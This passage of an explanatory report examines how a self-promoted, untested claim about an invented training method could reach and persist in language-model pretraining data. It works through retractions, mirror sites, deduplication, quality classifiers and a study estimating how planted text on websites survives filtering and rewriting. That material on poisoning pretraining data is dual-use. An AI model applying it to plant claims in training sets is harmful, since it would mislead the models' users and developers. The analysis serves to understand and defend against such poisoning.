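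Dermatologists would probably not have cited the preprint in a journal if it had been a third post on Medium. A deposit gives other authors something respectable to cite, which may be its most important effect for a claim like Ferrant averaging. A survey of training methods could then mention the technique in half a sentence without anyone having tried it.

### What a withdrawal removes

*Cureus* retracted the article sixteen months after publishing it, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the editors no longer trust the article's accuracy or origin. The authors disagreed with the decision.

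The notice does not contain the word "bixonimania". A person who opens it from the article can work out which disease the editors meant. But the notice and the article are separate documents during pretraining, and a model that learned from the notice alone would have nothing to connect it with the name. The notice, the article and the fake preprint each have their own DOI.

The server's notice is clearer. *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) keeps the preprint's title and gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for removal, so the name and the correction are on the same page. But the paper had already been online for 23 months. Its licence, which the notice still displays, lets anyone download, distribute and reuse the text with credit, and Preprints.org cannot recall copies people have already made.

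Training sets are copies of this kind, and Common Crawl keeps its old releases. The academic PDFs for Olmo 3 came from a crawl that ended in December 2024, when both preprints were online with no withdrawal notice and the *Cureus* article was a few days old. Nobody has shown that any of the three are in that collection. If any are, the 2026 withdrawals did not change those copies, and a developer who wanted to exclude them would have to check the collection against a current list of retractions.

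News outlets around the world eventually covered the bixonimania hoax, Wikipedia's editors wrote an article about it, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers. The disease was no longer a data void, because people outside the original team had written more about it than the team had.

An obscure training method is unlikely to attract that kind of attention, and the formal remedies don't fit it. Preprints.org withdrew a fabricated paper, and *Cureus* retracted an article over its references. The preprint on Ferrant averaging may honestly report a real experiment on one small model. Its author has overstated what the result means for larger models, but servers seldom withdraw papers for that, so the preprint would probably stay online with its DOI.

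## When one text is copied to many sites, does it count many times?

Many sites automatically republish preprints and Wikipedia drafts, so copies of an inventor's text may keep appearing even if the inventor writes nothing more. In the invented case of Ferrant averaging, ten of the thirteen pages about the method are copies. These copies add almost nothing to the evidence that the method halves the compute, but they can increase the method's share of a training set, depending on how closely they resemble each other and how the people who build the set handle duplicates.

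### Sites that copy

The simplest copying sites are Wikipedia mirrors. One of them, Wikiwand, shows Wikipedia's articles in a different layout, and Wikipedia's editors keep a long list of others. Mirrors generally copy published articles, so they are more likely to spread the inventor's sentence in an article on training neural networks than his declined draft. They keep the wording the same, but each adds its own menus and footers.

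A draft that Wikipedia declines can still be published elsewhere. EverybodyWiki accepts articles on subjects too obscure for Wikipedia, and Deletionpedia has archived articles that Wikipedia's editors deleted. Such sites are reasonable, since some of what Wikipedia rejects is accurate and useful to some people. But the text looks like an encyclopedia article there, and readers may not see why the reviewer declined it.

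Other sites change the wording. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by its language model, Grok. Some of the early articles were close copies of Wikipedia's, and others presented the same material in new words. If a method is known only from its inventor's text, a model's article about it will restate the inventor's account.

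Several sites also copy or summarize preprints. CORE gathers the full text of open-access papers from thousands of repositories. Semantic Scholar lists papers with their abstracts and, for many, a one-sentence machine summary, while alphaXiv and Emergent Mind publish longer AI-written explanations. A short summary can easily omit a qualification. If the preprint on Ferrant averaging reports a saving on one small model, the one-sentence version may just state that the method halves training compute.

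### Circular sourcing

Copying becomes more misleading when someone cites a copy as support for the original. The two documents then appear to confirm each other, although one took the claim from the other. This is called circular sourcing. Randall Munroe, creator of the web comic xkcd, coined "citogenesis" in 2011 for circular sourcing that involves Wikipedia.

In 2009, someone put the wrong release year into Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, giving 1991 instead of 1989. The BBC repeated the error in a 2011 article. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but editors found the error hard to remove because Wikipedia normally treats the BBC as a reliable source. They restored the right year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, discussed the mistake in 2019 as an example of citogenesis, and they cited KSNV's report for the correction.

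This happened without anyone lying, and the same could happen to Ferrant averaging. Suppose a researcher reads the inventor's sentence on Wikipedia and repeats it in a survey. A Wikipedia editor then notices that the sentence cites only the inventor's preprint and cites the survey instead. The survey looks like a better source under Wikipedia's rules because the researcher has no tie to the inventor. The dermatologists who cited the bixonimania preprint in *Cureus* had taken the first of these two steps.

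The watch's manufacturer knew the answer, but nobody knows whether Ferrant averaging works, so a similar error about it could last much longer.

### What ten copies are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies the difference between copies and independent reports. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5 percent equals odds of 1 to 19, or one true claim for every nineteen false ones. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability if the claim is false.

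Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of claims like the inventor's are correct, and that a page supporting such a claim is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. One page raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 13.6 percent. Ten independent pages multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total, and the claim becomes nearly certain.

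| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| One page | 3 | 14% |
| Ten independent pages | 59,049 | 99.97% |
| Ten copies of one page | 3 | 14% |

The multiplication is valid only if the pages are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the existence of one page doesn't change the probability of the others. Copies are not independent. A program that mirrors a whole site will copy a page about a false claim as readily as one about a true claim, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the original exists. A reader who mistakes ten copies for ten independent pages goes from 14 percent confidence in the claim to near certainty without learning anything new.

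Even a ratio of 3 is probably too high for the inventor's own page, because he believes in his method and would very likely post about it whether or not it works. If the chance of his posting were 95 percent for a method that works and 90 percent for one that doesn't, the ratio would be about 1.06, and the probability that the method works would rise only from 5 percent to 5.3 percent. Working code and detailed results are harder to produce for a method that fails, so a page with both should get a higher ratio than a bare announcement.

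People who copy selectively also provide some evidence, and how much depends on how well they tell true claims from false ones. Suppose nine engineers each repost the page, and each is 1.1 times as likely to repost a true claim as a false one. If they choose independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.1⁹, or about 7.1, and the probability reaches 27 percent. That is more than 14 percent but far less than 99.97 percent.

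A similar calculation applies to whether the field considers a method important. Reposts by specialists would show that they had noticed it, but automatic copies would not. One page was already enough to show that the method exists.

Pretraining does not discount copied text, so every document that repeats a claim and remains after deduplication gives the model another chance to learn it. The model may learn the claim better from rewordings than from exact copies.

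### How MinHash finds near-copies

Finding exact copies is easy. A program calculates a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each document and keeps one document per code. But changing a single character changes the code, so a copy on a mirror site counts as a new document if the site adds its own footer.

MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, finds pages that are nearly the same. It first breaks each page into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The Jaccard similarity of two pages, J, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two pages together.

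The sentence "Ferrant averaging halves the compute needed for training" has eight words, which make four five-word sequences. If another site writes "required" instead of "needed", three of the four sequences change. The two versions then share one of seven distinct sequences, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is about 0.14, although seven of the eight words are the same.

Billions of pages are too many to compare pair by pair, so the program gives each page a short signature. A hash function turns every sequence into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each page. The smallest number across two pages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. The pages have the same minimum exactly when that number comes from a sequence they share, which happens with probability J. Repeating the step with other hash functions gives each page a list of minimums,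 which serves as its signature.

The program then divides the list into b bands of r numbers, known as rows, and flags two pages as likely copies if they agree on every number in at least one band. Two pages agree on a whole band with probability Jʳ, so they fail to agree on it with probability 1 − Jʳ. They fail on all the bands with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the program flags them is therefore:

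1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

More rows make the test stricter, and more bands give each pair more chances to pass it.

### Why reworded copies escape

Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 rows for Olmo 3's web text, aiming to catch pages with a similarity of 0.80 or more. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used 14 bands of 8 rows for web text in more than a thousand languages other than English. Both teams compared sequences of five, using tokens for Olmo 3 and whole words for FineWeb2.

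The table shows the formula's results for a 600-word page, assuming that each word is one token and that no sequence occurs twice on the page. The rewordings replace words at random positions in the text.

| Copy | Similarity J | Flagged with 26 bands of 11 | Flagged with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text plus a 30-word footer | 0.95 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% of words replaced | 0.82 | 96% | 97% |
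| 5% of words replaced | 0.63 | 15% | 30% |
| 10% of words replaced | 0.42 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 20% of words replaced | 0.20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

This comparison almost always detects a mirror with a new footer, but it almost always misses a version with one word in ten replaced, because each replaced word breaks up to five sequences. The similarities for reworded pages come from a simple model, and real rewording is less evenly spread. A site that rewrites only one paragraph produces a much higher J than the table gives for the same number of changed words. But an AI-written encyclopedia article or a summary usually changes far more than a tenth of the wording and would share little with its source beyond names and stock phrases.

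*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives a more favourable account of MinHash, reporting that it was effective at catching text that had been lightly paraphrased or reordered. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts that MinHash will catch nearly every copy with 2 percent of the words replaced. Moving whole paragraphs changes only the sequences that run across the joins, so J stays high.

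### What Olmo 3's deduplication removed

Ettinger and colleagues reduced Olmo 3's web text from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion in three stages. They removed exact copies first, because hashing takes much less computation than MinHash. About 24 percent of the documents were repeats within a single Common Crawl release, and another 43 percent across releases.

The team next used MinHash with banding to flag likely near-copies, then limited false matches by checking directly how much the flagged pages overlapped. From each group of near-copies, they kept the page that Common Crawl had captured most recently. That page could be a mirror rather than the original, and a mirror might lack the original's notice that the text was a draft or an unreviewed preprint.

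In the last stage, the team looked for passages of at least 500 bytes, about 80 English words, that occurred more than once. They removed the repeats and kept at least one copy of each. This shortened the text by 14 percent but removed few whole documents.

The process would remove a smaller share of the copies of a claim with only a few mirrors than the overall reduction suggests. The team divided the documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each one separately, so it never compared pages in different shards. If documents go to shards at random, two near-copies have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same one. On average, 6.4 out of seven near-copies would survive, compared with about 32 out of a thousand, one in each shard.

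Deduplicating each shard separately therefore removes most copies of mass-produced text but leaves small groups of copies almost intact, such as those of an obscure claim mirrored on a few sites. The search for repeated passages has the same weakness because the team also ran it in separate shards. The weakness doesn't apply to exact copies, which the team compared across the whole collection.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that counts repeated passages across all shards, then uses a formula to decide how many copies to keep. The formula deletes frequent repeats heavily, especially long ones, but treats rare repeats cautiously. A passage with a handful of copies could therefore, by design, keep more of them than one with thousands.

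### Copy counts as a sign of quality

One reason to keep duplicates is that the number of copies can indicate that a page is useful. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, give several reasons why text repeats on the web. People repost a well-regarded article on several sites, companies reuse the same boilerplate millions of times, and Common Crawl captures the same page on different dates. Only some of these reasons suggest that the text is good.

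The main experimental evidence comes from *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025). They started from DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection that still contains many copies because its builders had also deduplicated in shards. They sampled it in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each sample. They compared the models on 22 tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

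| How the team chose the sample | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or dropped each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Removed all extra copies, then sampled at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sampled the original collection at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Used only documents with seven or more copies, one copy each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Keeping whole groups of copies produced the worst model, so repetition did harm. Yet a random sample of the original collection did better than a sample taken after deduplication. Both samples contained few repeats, but a page with many copies was more likely to enter the random one. Using only the most-copied pages worked about as well as the random sample, though this discarded over 96 percent of the documents. A ranking that combined the number of copies with a quality classifier's score worked best overall.

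These results are good evidence that much-copied pages are better training material on average, but weak evidence about any particular claim. The tests measured general ability, and an error about one obscure training method would not affect the scores. The collection had already passed a strict quality filter, so much-copied spam was probably rarer in it than on the web as a whole.

Developers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Ettinger and colleagues call the number of copies a weak signal of quality and chose to discard it. They started with a collection that had as little repetition as possible, then repeated the pages their quality classifier scored highest.

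Other developers remove near-copies, then put repetition back according to the number of copies. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters trained this way. Its developers gave a page with 2 to 5 duplicates a weight of 3, meaning that it appeared about three times as often in training as it otherwise would have. The weight was 5 for pages with up to 100 duplicates, 8 for up to 1,000, and 10 above that. They used a few broad levels because they considered duplication only an indirect indicator of quality. In their own analysis, groups of 1,000 or more usually consisted of disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other template text, so this caution was sensible.

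Penedo and colleagues object that such a scheme favours the most-copied pages, which they found were generally of lower quality. They counted the near-copies of each page, then checked how often their filters rejected pages with each copy count. In French and most of the other languages they examined, the filters rejected unique pages and the most-copied pages more often than those in between. They gave a weight of 10 to pages with the copy count that had the lowest rejection rate, a weight of 1 to those with any copy count that had an above-average rate, and intermediate weights to the rest. This weighting generally improved the models they trained. However, *FineWeb2* excludes English, and the best copy counts varied with the amount of text in each language.

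*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, continues this practice with optional weights that rise with the number of copies. The weights stop rising for very large groups of copies, which the collection's builders regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce counted how many times a document occurred, how many Common Crawl releases contained it, and how many domains it appeared on. They treat the number of releases as a sign of longevity and the number of domains as a sign of breadth. In their tests, frequent documents were often better, although they acknowledge that formal evidence in the literature is limited. They also keep several versions from each group of near-copies, so that a document worth repeating can appear in slightly different words.

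Counting domains instead of pages prevents one website from raising its total by publishing the same text a hundred times. But copies of one inventor's text on six domains still count as broad coverage.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, go further and describe each research team's filtering as an independent vote for the documents it keeps. They combined existing web collections in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, then selected the documents that appeared in at least two. In Arabic, a model trained on the selected text scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for one trained on the best single collection.

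The selection worked, but the collections were less independent of each other than the argument assumes. Most of them filter the same pool of crawled pages. One of them, CulturaX, also includes mC4, the multilingual version of C4, which is another of the collections. The Arabic parts of C4 and CulturaX share over 9 billion tokens, and CulturaX must have taken some of that text from mC4 rather than selecting it independently. As with the ten web pages, agreement between collections is weaker evidence if one copied from another.

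### When a mirrored claim gains

Suppose six of the ten copies of the text on Ferrant averaging are mirrors of the Wikipedia draft, each with its own footer, and the other four are rewordings on other sites. Suppose too that all thirteen pages pass the earlier filters and that MinHash detects the mirrors but not the rewordings. The table shows how many times a model would train on the inventor's account in one pass through the data.

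| Treatment of copies | Draft and six mirrors | Preprint, blog post and four rewordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Near-copies removed across the whole collection | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Near-copies removed within 32 random shards | about 6.4 | 6 | about 12.4 |
| Near-copies removed, then K2-V2's weights applied | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Thorough deduplication removes the advantage of copying a text unchanged to many sites, but a claim still gains from reworded copies. Weighting each text by its number of copies restores much of the lost advantage, but only for copies similar enough for MinHash to group. A claim with both unchanged and reworded copies can therefore benefit twice. Under the scheme in *FineWeb2*, the draft's weight could be anywhere from 1 to 10, depending on how the filters had treated other groups of seven copies in the same language.

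The effect is small overall, since a dozen pages are a tiny fraction of a collection of billions, but it is larger relative to other obscure claims. The student's one modest preprint about a trick that worked once, with no mirrors, would have a weight of 1 under K2-V2's scheme. The inventor's draft would have a weight of 5, although each is a single source and nobody has tested either method.

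## Do quality filters keep promotional technical text out?

Copies of an inventor's text reach a model only if they pass the developers' filters, and most web pages don't. A carefully written promotional page contains little that would trigger the rule-based filters, so the most likely obstacle is the quality classifier that scores the remaining pages. Whether it stops a page on Ferrant averaging depends on what its developers trained it to score highly.

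### How developers make a quality classifier

The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, is one of the best documented. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), its builders used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, to score 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5. Scoring the whole web this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate Llama's scores. The smaller model uses an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represent its content, then calculates a score from those numbers with a linear regression.

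The builders ran the small model on FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens. They rounded each page's score to a whole number and kept pages scoring 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, gives the share removed as about 92 percent. On 50,000 test pages, the small model scored 82 percent on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrongly admitted and wrongly rejected pages. The builders treated Llama's scores as the right answers, so this figure shows only how well the small model matches Llama's scores.

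Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reprint Llama's instructions in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. A page earns its points one at a time.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic |
| 2 | Material relevant to education, even if it is superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | Coherent text that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula" |
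| 4 | Clear and consistent writing, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material that is thorough and easy to follow |

None of the points depend on whether the page's statements are true or whether its author has a stake in them. Under the instructions, a page can earn the first point even if it includes "advertisements and promotional material". Llama might mark down an obvious falsehood without being told to, but an untested claim about training costs isn't obviously false. The small model also scores each page separately, so it can't check whether anyone else has confirmed the claim.

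The instructions put highly technical pages at some disadvantage, because the builders told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour pages like arXiv abstracts. Even so, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia articles and academic papers better than one trained on the unfiltered collection. The filter also reduced the share of pages about business and finance. An inventor's explanation of his method would therefore probably pass the filter more easily than a sales page for it.

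Other developers skip the scoring and train a classifier to recognise text that resembles good examples. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used chatbot conversations, instructions with model-written answers, and simple explanations from Reddit as good examples, and ordinary web pages as bad ones.

Some newer filters score pages on several qualities. *CuraWeb* (2026) rates writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and rejects any page that falls short on any one, which reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu instructions for German pages and adds scores for coherence and information value. A well-written page about a method that doesn't work could score well on all of these measures.

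### What the scores measure

For classifiers trained on examples, a formula shows what the score means. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier as

s = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is the probability of the text among the good examples and p(web) is its probability among ordinary web pages. A text that is nine times as likely among the good examples scores 0.9. If a true page and a false page are equally typical of both sets, they get the same score.

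The formula favours text that differs from the ordinary web as well as text that resembles the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on pages filtered more and more strictly. The models generally did better on exam questions, but for all but one set of good examples, they eventually got worse at predicting those examples. The team concluded that the filter works mainly by removing noise, and that what it measures as quality is close to similarity of style or subject. A tidy encyclopedia-style draft does not count as noise in this sense.

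Subject and format also explain much of what the FineWeb-Edu classifier does. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then sampled pages at random to match the classifier's mix of topics and formats. Models trained on these pages achieved 84 percent of the classifier's average improvement on nine tests. The pages the classifier favours include science and technology, knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing, the kinds an inventor would naturally write to explain a method. When the researchers did the same for a classifier trained on examples, they achieved only 35 percent of its improvement, so that classifier relies more on differences between pages of the same kind.

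Wettig and colleagues suggest that scores for individual pages might capture factual errors, which their categories do not. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested an older filter for this ability by rebuilding the one OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which separates Wikipedia, books and selected web pages from the rest of the web. The rebuilt filter gave similar scores to 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and with samples this large, any real difference is probably small. However, the reliability ratings were for whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles.

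The same filter scored 12,100 essays from an English exam. An essay's topic predicted its score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored highest. In opinion pieces from school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. These results suggest that the filter would favour a long, impersonal article over a short blog post by the same inventor.

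Quality filters may also slightly favour a lone inventor over a company. *AboutMe* (2024), which studied how filters treat pages where people and organisations describe themselves, found that most filters gave individuals higher scores on average than organisations in the same field.

### Rewording pages in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how style affects classifier scores by rewording web pages while trying to keep the content the same. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, reword each one in the style of Wikipedia. The model had to keep every fact, add nothing new, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two Nvidia classifiers.

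| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, reworded | Share that newly reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or lower before rewording. For FineWeb-Edu, the figure in the paper's abstract is about 7 percent instead of 6, possibly because it also includes pages that started between 2 and 3. The paper's table of results has only mean scores, so it can't be used to resolve the difference. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 8 percent of the text, although most reworded pages still failed.

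The three classifiers are not fully independent, because they all use the same embedding model. But the effect appeared in all 26 subject areas tested. In samples of 20,000 pages from each area, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the reworded versions a higher average score.

Some of this increase may be deserved, since the criteria reward clear organisation and rewording can improve it. But in one of the paper's examples, a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 when it was rewritten under the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", though it had become no more educational. FineWeb-Edu's builders would round the new score up to a passing 3. The rewording was automatic, and the researchers acknowledge that it must have introduced some errors, so the percentages are approximate.

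The researchers also checked whether Llama's scores were too high. Three students rated each of 100 documents using the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The small classifiers may therefore give inflated scores partly because they were trained on Llama's. This gap is probably not typical of the web, because the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording.

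An inventor who writes a Wikipedia draft puts his claim in the style that raises quality scores. If the blog post and the draft on Ferrant averaging contain the same facts, the draft is more likely to pass the filter, even though Wikipedia's reviewers declined it.

### Can a filter look for marketing instead?

Some researchers want to replace the single quality score with separate labels. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label pages for 18 properties, including how far commercial interests affect a page's objectivity. They applied the labels to 10,000 pages from each of the five quality levels in Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's filtered web collection. Even the highest level contained pages labelled as heavily commercial or pure marketing, though its pages were still better written and more informative on average than those at lower levels.

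A label for commercial bias is a more direct defence against promotional text than a score for educational value. But Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against another model's judgments, not people's, and had not yet tested whether filtering with them improves a trained model. The label would work best on text that sounds commercial, so a neutral description of Ferrant averaging, with no product for sale, could get a low rating for commercial bias even though its only source is the inventor.

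### How often does planted text get through?

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted on other people's websites would reach a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities of passing each step from website to training set. They applied it to public comments. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the planting by replacing comments in Common Crawl pages with short questions and answers, then processed the pages with the published tools for Olmo 3.

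| Step | Passes this step | Left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5 percent, so the whole estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.0013. In other words, if someone tried to plant a comment on every page in the crawl, about 0.13 percent of the pages would carry one into the training data. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but the measured rates multiply to 0.13.)

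Graf and colleagues compare the estimated share for comments with that of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool (6.67 million out of 9.97 billion). The comparison is rough because the estimate for comments is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after filtering. The share for comments would be higher if it were also measured after filtering.

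However, the 3.4 percent of pages with comments includes many on sites that require an account to post. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23 percent of pages with comments let people post without one. If the pages that require an account were excluded, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 percent, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

The filters removed most of the planted comments because they removed most of the pages tested, with or without planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones, and the difference was not significant. The classifier scores a whole page, so a short comment barely changes the score. In one test, a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the filters on a page that scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

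Text advertisements supplied by outside networks almost never get into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined over a million slots for these advertisements and found no text advertisements in the archived pages. Browsers load them separately, after the page itself, so Common Crawl stores little more than empty frames. It does store promotion written into the page's own text.

### When the author owns the page

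The inventor of Ferrant averaging can publish on his own blog instead of finding an open comment section. In the estimate, this raises the chance that he can place the text from 3.4 percent to 100 percent. Text extraction is also more likely to keep the main text of a page than a comment below it, although it may lose the equations. An article in English should pass the language filters, which removed about 60 percent of the remaining comment pages.

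Suppose, for illustration, that a page stored by Common Crawl is certain to get through all these steps. It must still pass the rule-based filters and the quality classifier, which has a probability of 0.288 × 0.471, or about 13.6 percent. This is roughly a hundred times the estimate for comments. At that rate, an average of fewer than two of the thirteen pages about Ferrant averaging would get through. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 85 percent. The true chance would be lower because pages with similar text tend to get similar scores.

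The 13.6 percent figure is not a reliable forecast. The two rates come from pages with comments, many of which are very different from a technical article. A clean explanation might pass more often, and a page full of symbols might fail. Graf and colleagues started with pages already in Common Crawl, so their figures don't account for the chance that the crawler never finds an obscure blog. They also tested only Olmo 3's filters. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which removes over 90 percent of the text it scores, would probably be harder to pass.

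The preprint may never go through the quality classifier. Ettinger and colleagues removed academic PDFs from Olmo 3's data if they were not in English, contained private information, or consisted largely of tables or numbers. They also removed PDFs in which spam and search-engine keywords made up more than 0.4 percent of the words. They mention no quality classifier for the PDFs in the main stage of pretraining. An ordinary preprint on Ferrant averaging would easily pass these checks.

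### Rewriting pages into new training text

A page that a quality filter rejects may still reach the training data in rewritten form. Good web text is limited, so some developers use a model to rewrite web pages and train on the results. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a method that rewrites every page in its starting collection, on the theory that many pages contain useful but poorly structured knowledge. A quality classifier then selects the best rewrites. *RePro* (2025) also scores rewrites with the same measure as the original pages and adds the best ones to the training set.

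Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives rewriting. They added several kinds to pages that had passed all the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Fluent claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 percent and questions repeated word for word in 1.0 percent.

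The claim about Ferrant averaging might survive more often, since it would be the page's main subject instead of a comment on something else. The rewrite could also score higher than the original, given what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found about Wikipedia's style. An inventor's blog post that failed the filter could then pass once a model had rewritten it. This is an inference from separate experiments.

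### Repeating the highest-scoring pages

Developers can also use quality scores to decide how often a model trains on a page. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, describes using one classifier's scores both to remove pages and to weight the rest.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a separate curve for each topic to set how many times pages are repeated according to their quality. In one comparison, they needed 250 billion tokens from a collection of 1 trillion. Repeating the best 5 percent and filling the rest with single copies of other pages gave better results than taking the best quarter once. Based on experiments, they allowed at most seven repetitions, since further repetition soon stops helping.

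The area under a topic's curve is the amount of training text relative to the original amount. The example scheme drops the lowest 40 percent of pages and includes the top 5 percent seven times. If the 55 percent in between appear once each and all pages are the same length, the total is 0.05 × 7 + 0.55 × 1, or 0.90 of the original, and the top 5 percent of pages supply 39 percent of the training text. The real curves rise more gradually, but they also give a few pages a large share of the text.

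High-scoring pages can also appear again later in training. In Olmo 3's next stage, 22.5 percent of the 100 billion tokens came from a high-quality selection of Common Crawl pages.

If the Wikipedia draft on Ferrant averaging scored in the top 5 percent of its topic, the model would train on it seven times under the example scheme, as often as if seven sites had carried the draft and nobody had removed the copies.

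## How many documents does it take for a model to absorb an obscure claim?

Even training on the Wikipedia draft seven times gives a model very little text about Ferrant averaging. Early research on rare facts suggests that so little text may have almost no effect on the model.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that named both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 33 percent of the documents in a sample the researchers read had enough information to answer the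 question, and another 27 percent had something relevant.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents. Both versions of the model did badly on questions with few, so those few documents had made little difference.

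### What newer models recall

Larger models know more rare facts, but frequency still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

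Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two coefficients imply that ten times as many works on a topic would help about as much as doubling the model's size.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32 works. Larger models did recall less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. An unknown preprint would have far fewer citations than either figure.

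Smith and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they used the number of works on a topic as a stand-in for the amount of text about it. The formula explains 60 percent of the variation in scores, but the study cannot prove that frequency causes better recall.

When small models didn't know a reference, they made one up. Qwen3 8B named authors called Smith on all 24 topics.

### Four ways to absorb a claim

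A model could absorb the claim about Ferrant averaging to different degrees:

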